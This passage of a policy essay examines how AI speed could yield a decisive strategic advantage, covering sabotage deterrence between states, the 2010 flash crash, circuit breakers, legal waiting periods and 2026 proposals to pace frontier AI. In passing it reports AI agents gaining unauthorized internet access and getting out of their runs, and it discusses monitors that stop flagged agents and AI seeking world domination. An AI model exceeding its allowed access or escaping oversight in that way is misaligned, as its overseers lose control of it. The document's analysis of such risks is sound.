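
In all three cases, the attacker took territory long before others could respond, but speed didn't decide whether it kept that territory. Britain retook the Falklands and a coalition retook Kuwait because the territory was still there to recapture, and they had enough force and were willing to use it. Retaking Crimea would have meant fighting a nuclear power.

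### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. It did not dominate the world in those four years. Communist governments consolidated control of most of Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

The bombs may have been too few to be decisive. The United States had about nine in 1946 and 50 in 1948, and its bombers would have had to get through Soviet air defenses. Readers of Bostrom's book debated this on *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another of Grace's posts for the reading group. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would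 probably have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

American leaders may also have been unwilling to try. An unprovoked attack would have killed huge numbers of people in a country that had just been an ally, and the public wanted its soldiers home. A third reader pointed out that a government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of world domination or its own destruction, but that an AI system without that caution might accept it.

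Leaders also felt no urgency. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

The explanations have different implications for AI. If the obstacle was production, an actor that could turn its lead into usable force within weeks might succeed where the United States did not. If the obstacle was unwillingness, the goals of the leading government or AI system would matter more than its speed. Nobody can easily tell which obstacle mattered more, because the United States never tried.

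### How large a lead is decisive?

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* he argues that whether the leading AI project gets one depends on how its lead compares with the speed of the final improvement:

1. Competing projects in important technologies are usually a few months to a few years apart. The United States, for example, launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union did.
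2. If an AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the next one starts.
3. If the change takes years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together.
4. If it takes months, either could happen.

Suppose the abilities of every project double at a constant rate, and the second project is always six months behind. The leader's advantage is then:

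2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage after a six-month lead |
| --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

The same six-month lead can therefore be a minor advantage or an overwhelming one. But a project can be far ahead of its nearest rival without being able to outcompete the rest of the world. Readers of *Superintelligence 7* discussed a rough estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then, its output would be only $10 trillion, about an eighth of the world economy at the time. To become 10,000 times more capable than its nearest rival with a six-month lead, the team would have to double its abilities every two weeks.

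One reader objected that such a project would not need to outproduce everyone, because it could steal, or concentrate on defeating the world's armies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought a very successful company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. He accepted that very fast progress could lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised people. Grace noted that until a project does most of its own improvement, it improves mainly through the work of the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably advancing at a similar pace.

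### Sabotaging a rival before it finishes

If a lead could become decisive, rivals might attack while they still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence before it succeeds, and that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. A country whose rival builds a superintelligence could lose its independence if the rival controls the system, and might not survive if the rival loses control of it. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

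They describe a series of increasingly aggressive steps. A state would start by spying on its rival's AI developers and could then secretly interfere with the training of a model. If that failed, it could openly attack data centers or their power supplies, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Data centers would be difficult to protect because nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground can take three to five times as long.

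Governments have considered attacks of this kind before. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so leaders may instead decide to live with a rival's new weapon.

The proposal depends on governments seeing the danger in time. Suppose a project is 24 months from superintelligence at its present pace, and a rival government needs six months to find out, decide and sabotage it. The government has plenty of time. But Hendrycks and colleagues also think AI systems that do their own research might make a decade of progress in a year. At that pace the 24 months would become 2.4, and the government would be too late unless it attacked before the acceleration began,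 on the basis of a forecast.

Mazarr, who works at the American research institute RAND, thinks in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that such a threat would not be credible. He first made this criticism with two colleagues in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). In his view, there is no obvious point at which an attack becomes justified, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other country without nuclear weapons. A country that can finish before its rival strikes would also have little to fear from the threat.

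Suppose intelligence officers watch 40 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. They recognize a real bid 90 percent of the time and raise false alarms about 10 percent of the other projects. On average, that gives 0.9 correct alarms and 3.9 false ones, so about 19 percent of alarms are correct. A government that sabotaged every project that raised an alarm would mostly attack harmless ones, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late to stop the real bid.

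Satellites can detect a missile launch, but Pruet and colleagues point out that important discoveries made inside a small data center might be impossible to see from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree to inspections rather than rely on spying alone, perhaps using AI systems that check a project without revealing its secrets. Inspections would improve estimates of a rival's progress, but the two sides would still have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance.

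Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, not on a standing threat to attack first. A government that expects sabotage at any moment has the same reason to act early as Schelling's homeowner.

### Could speed alone win a war?

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger questions whether an AI lead would be decisive at all. He accepts that AGI would certainly make decisions faster than people, but thinks that four things would limit the benefit:

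- **Nuclear weapons.** Even one missile that survived an attempt to disarm a country could do intolerable harm to the attacker, so no rational government would make the attempt.
- **Supply.** Armies quickly destroy whatever equipment they can find, so an army that fights faster also has to replace its drones and vehicles faster.
- **Countermeasures.** In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming equipment and nets. A weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target.
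- **Politics.** The United States had far more military power than its opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq, and still could not impose the kind of government it wanted.

Weisiger also doubts that better judgment would guarantee victory, because opponents learn to be unpredictable. His example is Germany's attack on France in 1940, a brilliant plan that was still a gamble. Germany drew French and British forces north into Belgium and the Netherlands and sent its tanks through the Ardennes hills. If the French and British generals had understood this sooner and moved their forces, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. They did not, and German tanks reached the English Channel ten days after the attack began. The example also shows the value of speed, since a faster army making the same gamble would have given the generals even less time to respond.

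Supply needs and countermeasures would probably slow an army fighting its way across a country. They matter less for cyberattacks, where Weisiger thinks AI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin. He expects critical systems to survive such attacks because many are not connected to any network. The political limit also matters less to an attacker that wants only to stop the people it defeats from interfering, not to govern them.

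Weisiger says little about AI that speeds up the invention of weapons. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, describes a scenario with a century of military advances, from horses and rifles to stealth aircraft, in less than a decade. Countries would then have to develop countermeasures as quickly as the weapons appeared. A country with the same research tools might invent countermeasures in time, but it would also need factories to make them.

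### What leaders believe about time

A government may attack because it wrongly believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Weisiger thinks AI will lead to this kind of war only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about how quickly AI would matter. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, likewise argues that leaders' expectations of AGI will affect stability whether or not they are right.

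Pruet and colleagues compare gradual and abrupt progress in AI. If AI improves gradually as developers add computing power, a country that is behind loses little by waiting. If it improves abruptly, the country has a stronger reason to attack its rival's AI projects first. Suppose sabotage would do the country 40 units of harm, including the likely retaliation. If falling behind would do only 10, the country should wait. If falling behind might do 200, the country does better to attack once it thinks the chance of that loss is above 20 percent. A country that believes it will have time to respond is therefore less likely to attack, even if nothing else about the rivalry changes.

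Beliefs about time could also change how carefully a government decides. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants had to recommend a US response to AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Officials might act differently in a real crisis, but the exercises suggest that they may give up safeguards against bad decisions because they think there's no time for them.

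Experts also disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which no country knows how close the others are to AGI, so quick and open progress could reduce the risk of a mistake. Miles Brundage replies that racing makes companies and governments neglect safety, an objection that would hold even if every country knew exactly how far the others had got.

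The main proposals for avoiding a war differ in what a government has to do in time:

| Proposal | What a state does | What it has to do in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Threatens to sabotage any bid for dominance | Recognize and stop the project before it succeeds |
| Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* | Makes its AI industry hard to disable and develops ways to counter a rival's new military capabilities | Have the countermeasures ready before the rival can use its advantage |
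| Mazarr | Promises not to attack, keeps up in AI and prepares its society for disruption | Notice if it is falling decisively behind |

RAND's Rideout strategy borrows an idea from nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy depends less than sabotage does on recognizing one critical moment. But it would fail if a rival's new weapons appeared faster than the United States could counter them, or if the country couldn't recover from a first attack.

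OpenAI's paper offers no comparable strategy. Pruet and colleagues mostly want AI companies to help governments learn how quickly capabilities will change. They also suggest measuring how long a country would take in an emergency to get its computing power running after the political decision to use it. Dispersed data centers might help little in a crisis if that took months. They add that it hardly matters for planning whether much more capable AI is two or ten years away, because institutions for international security take longer than either to change.

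*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AI race as a game and finds that countries may also have reason to cooperate once the model includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals.

### If rivals are a few months behind

Suppose AI makes one country's military research ten times faster, and a rival gets an equally good system six months later. During those six months the leader does five years' worth of research at the old pace and the rival does half a year's worth, so the leader is 4.5 years' worth of research ahead. But once the rival has its system, it can do that much research in 5.4 months. If neither country's research speeds up further, the rival reaches each new discovery less than six months after the leader.

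How much this matters depends on how soon the leader can use a discovery. If a new weapon takes two years to build, the rival starts building its own version, or a defense against it, long before the leader's is ready. The leader then has the weapon for less than six months before the rival does, much less time than the American nuclear monopoly lasted. If the discovery is a way to break into the rival's computers, the leader could use it the same day. A lead of a few months is therefore much more dangerous in cyberattacks than in fields that depend on factories.

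*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies to examine when an early lead in AGI fades and when it grows. Copying and limits on how quickly a country can invest tend to close the gap. But the leader may earn more from its AI, buy more chips and learn from wider use, and these advantages can widen the gap even if AI does not improve itself. Both outcomes are common in the simulations, which assume that AI can replace human labor perfectly and that people can control it. The simulations show what could happen under those assumptions but don't estimate how likely it is.

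Suppose the leader is 20 percent ahead and the gap grows by 10 percent a year because the forces that widen it are stronger than those that close it. The lead reaches 22 percent after one year and 52 percent after ten. A policy that reduces the gap by ten points would halve it at the start but remove less than a fifth of it ten years later. Sytsma finds that a follower gains much more by acting early, and warns that the time available may be shorter than governments usually take to make policy.

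A rival that got similar AI a few months later would also find it easier to defend itself. Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack, so a country may not need to match every capability the leader has. It would then have less reason to sabotage the leader's projects, unless it feared that a few months' delay would be too long.

Similar AI systems on both sides would not give leaders more time to think. Two armies that let AI choose their responses could go from a misunderstanding to a battle before any minister heard about it. Schelling's problem might get worse as both systems became faster, even if neither side gained an advantage over the other.

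Faster AI could also change how states balance against rivals. A government can use AI to design weapons and repair computer systems without asking anyone abroad. To form an alliance, governments must agree on what each will contribute, and their parliaments may have to approve the treaty. If AI speeds up research much more than diplomacy, countries will probably rely more on their own weapons, and small countries that depend on allies will have the most to lose.

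## Can responders be sped up or fast actors slowed down?

Responders have a better chance of stopping an action if they respond sooner or make the actor wait, and they can also keep the power to undo the action afterwards. Financial exchanges have tried all three, because computers were trading faster than people could follow long before AI agents became a concern.

### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The figures come from a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US securities and futures markets respectively.

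The sudden fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. A fund manager had started a computer program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to the report quoted in Mother Jones (2010). If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program's target for the next minute would rise from 900 to 4,500.

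During the flash crash, trading volume was a bad guide to how many people wanted to buy, because high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., investors who wanted to get out sold about 80,000 contracts, while investors who wanted to hold them bought only about 50,000.

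At 2:45:28 the price dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1 percent, in about half a second, on sales of just 1,100 contracts. The executive chairman of CME, which runs the exchange, gave these figures to the US Senate (Duffy 2010). CME's computers then automatically stopped trading for five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but no trades went through (IFM 2011). Buyers returned and the price began to rise, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

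The pause interrupted a chain reaction in which falling prices triggered automatic sell orders. Hardly anyone can reassess a market in five seconds, so most of the new orders probably came from computers or from people who had already decided what they would pay. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery. It has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the SEC (2010) also dated the start of the rebound to the pause. Nobody can know how far the price would have fallen without it.

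Many individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini recovered, and some briefly traded for a penny. That evening the exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. They could do this because they had a record of every trade and buyers would not receive their shares for another three days. Unlike the five-second pause, which gave responders more time, the cancellations undid some of the damage afterward.

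### Do circuit breakers help?

Circuit breakers are rules that halt trading after a large price move. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent, and they close for the day at 20 percent. Trading stopped at the 7 percent threshold four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on three of those days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The halts could not change the news, but they may have given people time to take it in.

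China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5 percent fall and a full closure at 7 percent. The market triggered both on the first day. Three days later it closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule. Many traders had probably rushed to sell before a closure they saw coming, which made the closure more likely.

Circuit breakers therefore seem to work best against price moves that have little to do with news, such as the 2010 flash crash, and badly when everyone can see a halt coming and gains by acting before it. Even the advisers who thought the five-second pause had worked well warned that it might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

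### A race for speed that does not end by itself

Circuit breakers don't change traders' reasons to be fast. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim traced those reasons to exchanges' practice of matching orders one at a time, in order of arrival.

The E-Mini trades in Chicago, and a fund that follows the same index trades in New York. Budish and colleagues showed in a 2013 version of the paper that their prices move together over minutes but that the correlation breaks down over milliseconds. When the Chicago price rises, the New York price is briefly out of date, and the first trader to buy in New York makes a nearly certain profit. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit on each one hardly changed, and slides on the paper, *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*,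 describe it as looking like a constant.

In most businesses competition reduces such profits, but here it only reduces the time in which somebody collects them. If every firm becomes ten times faster, the fastest firm still wins, so each has to keep investing to avoid falling behind. In 2010 a company finished a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13.

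Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Suppose one trader is a millisecond faster than another. Under the present rules, the faster trader wins every time. With batches of 100 milliseconds, the slower trader's order misses the auction only if the news arrives in the last millisecond:

1 ÷ 100 = 1 percent of the time

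Otherwise both orders reach the same auction, and the one offering the better price wins. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues added that batch auctions should make small flash crashes less likely, because traders would offer to buy and sell more at each price.

A tenth of a second is too short for a person to respond. Batch trading protects the market by making extra speed almost worthless, so it would not slow an actor whose speed is useful for other reasons. Exchanges have shown little interest in batch trading. Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to match orders in batches every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

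### Waiting periods in law

Some laws make powerful organizations wait long enough for people to respond:

| Action | Delay | What happens if someone ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large US merger | Usually 30 days after the firms notify the authorities, and longer if the authorities demand more documents | A fine of more than $50,000 a day |
| New US federal regulation | Usually 30 days after publication, or 60 for a major rule | A court can refuse to enforce the rule |
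| Online purchase in the EU | 14 days in which the buyer can cancel | If the seller hides the right to cancel, the buyer gets up to 12 more months |

The merger rule dates from 1976. Before then, US authorities often learned of a merger too late to prevent it, and separating the two firms afterwards was slow. In 1957 the government sued to undo a merger of two gas pipeline companies, El Paso and Pacific Northwest, and splitting them took 17 years. The rule's waiting period slows the merging firms, and the notice lets the authorities start work before the merger. The EU's cooling-off rule lets the seller act at once but makes the sale reversible.

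These delays are enforceable because the actor can't easily finish in secret or alone. A merger needs shareholders, banks and lawyers, who usually won't help complete an illegal one, and the result is public. An agency needs the courts to enforce its rules. But an AI company can train a model in its own data center and start using it without any outsider noticing.

### Deciding in advance

The previous sections described officials who grounded aircraft or closed a bank within hours because they already had the authority. CME went further by choosing the rule for its pause beforehand and having a computer apply it, so decision latency on the day was close to zero.

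The US government used existing powers to restrict access to AI models in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. But controls on who can use a model do not necessarily stop its maker from using it for research.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a broader standing authority. In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He proposed mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Congress would have to go through its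 slow process only once, to create the authority. After that, the response time for each model would depend on the agency.

Automated monitoring can shorten a response further if the monitor is allowed to stop what it flags. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, most of the delay came after a monitor had flagged the agent. An automatic stop would have ended the run at once, leaving people to decide only whether to restart it. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day, its monitor wrongly stops one in a hundred, and a person needs ten minutes to check each false alarm. The checks would take about 17 hours a day, or roughly two people's full-time work. A larger company could handle that easily, provided that the stopped work was not urgent.

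AI can help officials read complaints, spot patterns and draft orders. It would do little to shorten steps such as clearing the shops in the heater example or completing the procedures required for a workplace safety standard.

Responders also gain time if they learn of a danger before anyone can use it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but cryptographers still formed an emergency review group, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

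### When both sides respond automatically

Automatic responses can also set each other off. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same textbook about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268

Starting from $100, the price takes about 52 rounds to reach $23.7 million, the highest price a biologist saw before one seller stepped in. The programs changed prices about once a day, so people had weeks to notice. At one round a second, the same rise would have taken less than a minute.

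The defense analyst Paul Scharre fears a military version of this, which he calls a flash war. Each army's system might respond to the other's moves within seconds, and small clashes could grow before commanders understood what was happening. Armies keep their systems secret, so neither side can test beforehand how the two will interact. Warring states also have no equivalent of the exchange that could stop all E-Mini traders at once.

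The danger is greatest where weapons act quickly, as in cyberattacks and missile defense. Ships and tanks move slowly enough for ministers to intervene. Governments can also decline to automate the most dangerous steps. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents. It would help once someone had noticed an incident, but not during an exchange that lasted seconds.

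Automatic responses are much safer if they only stop something. If a network wrongly blocks a foreign computer, someone can unblock it the next day. An automatic counterattack does damage that people can't reverse, and it can trigger a response from the other side's system.

### Proposals to pace AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slower pace now.

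A company can slow down alone, but it may then lose its place to a rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. The trading firms had the same problem with their cables.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei opposes halting progress, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

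Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed the obstacles as competition at home and with China, the pursuit of profit, and President Trump's opposition. Eleven weeks later, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement.

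Amodei returned to the subject on November 30, calling for a law that would let regulators block a model's training, internal use or release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The law would also bar companies from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of this restriction.

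The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. Suppose, as he does, that self-improving AI needs six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. The real delay would be shorter still, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime:

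delay = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model)

Over six generations, this gives:

| Waiting period | Delay if each model makes research 20% faster than the last | Delay if each model doubles its speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 14 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 270 days |

Even the longest wait is shorter than the extra year Amodei hopes for. The wait may still be useful for testing each model before it is used in research, and Amodei says a regulator could extend it. He also proposes blocking models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, but he has not said what those levels should be. If companies saw such a limit coming, they might rush to train models before it took effect, as the Chinese traders rushed to sell.

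The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new level. They would measure progress mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. Amodei would apply the law only to companies building the most advanced models, which partly answers this objection.

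### What the training pauses showed

OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused work on its most advanced models after the attack on Hugging Face. On September 20, another model got unauthorized access to the internet, and OpenAI announced a wider pause within five days. Altman and Brockman say it came "at a real competitive cost".

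Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This is some evidence that the delay was useful, though the number does not measure how serious the problems were.

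The pauses suggest that a company can stop its own training within days of deciding to, because it controls the computers. They don't show how quickly a government could make an unwilling company stop. OpenAI acted only after its agents had got out, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Altman and Brockman complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

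*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four ways to organize a pause. Companies could stop voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to stop under certain conditions, let one auditor test all their models and stop if any fails, or be legally required to test and stop. By December 2026 the companies had reached only the voluntary kind, although Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators.

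Evaluators shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, but they can't force anyone to act on it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had warned the bank for more than a year before it failed. Evaluators may also see less than the companies promised. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not granted full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

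AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests checking computing power, which is easier to count. Companies would reserve a minimum share of it for safety work, and auditors inside the company would check the allocation. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that share, so auditors would not have to decide which research counts as safety. If the minimum rose from 20 to 50 percent, a company with 100,000 chips would have 50,000 left for other work instead of 80,000. How much this slowed its progress would depend on whether more thinking can replace experiments, which is unsettled.

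Such checks would cover only the countries that agreed to them. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement. Until there is an agreement, a company in either country can continue while its rivals wait. A company can restart a paused training run at any time, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so any check on that model has to come before its release.
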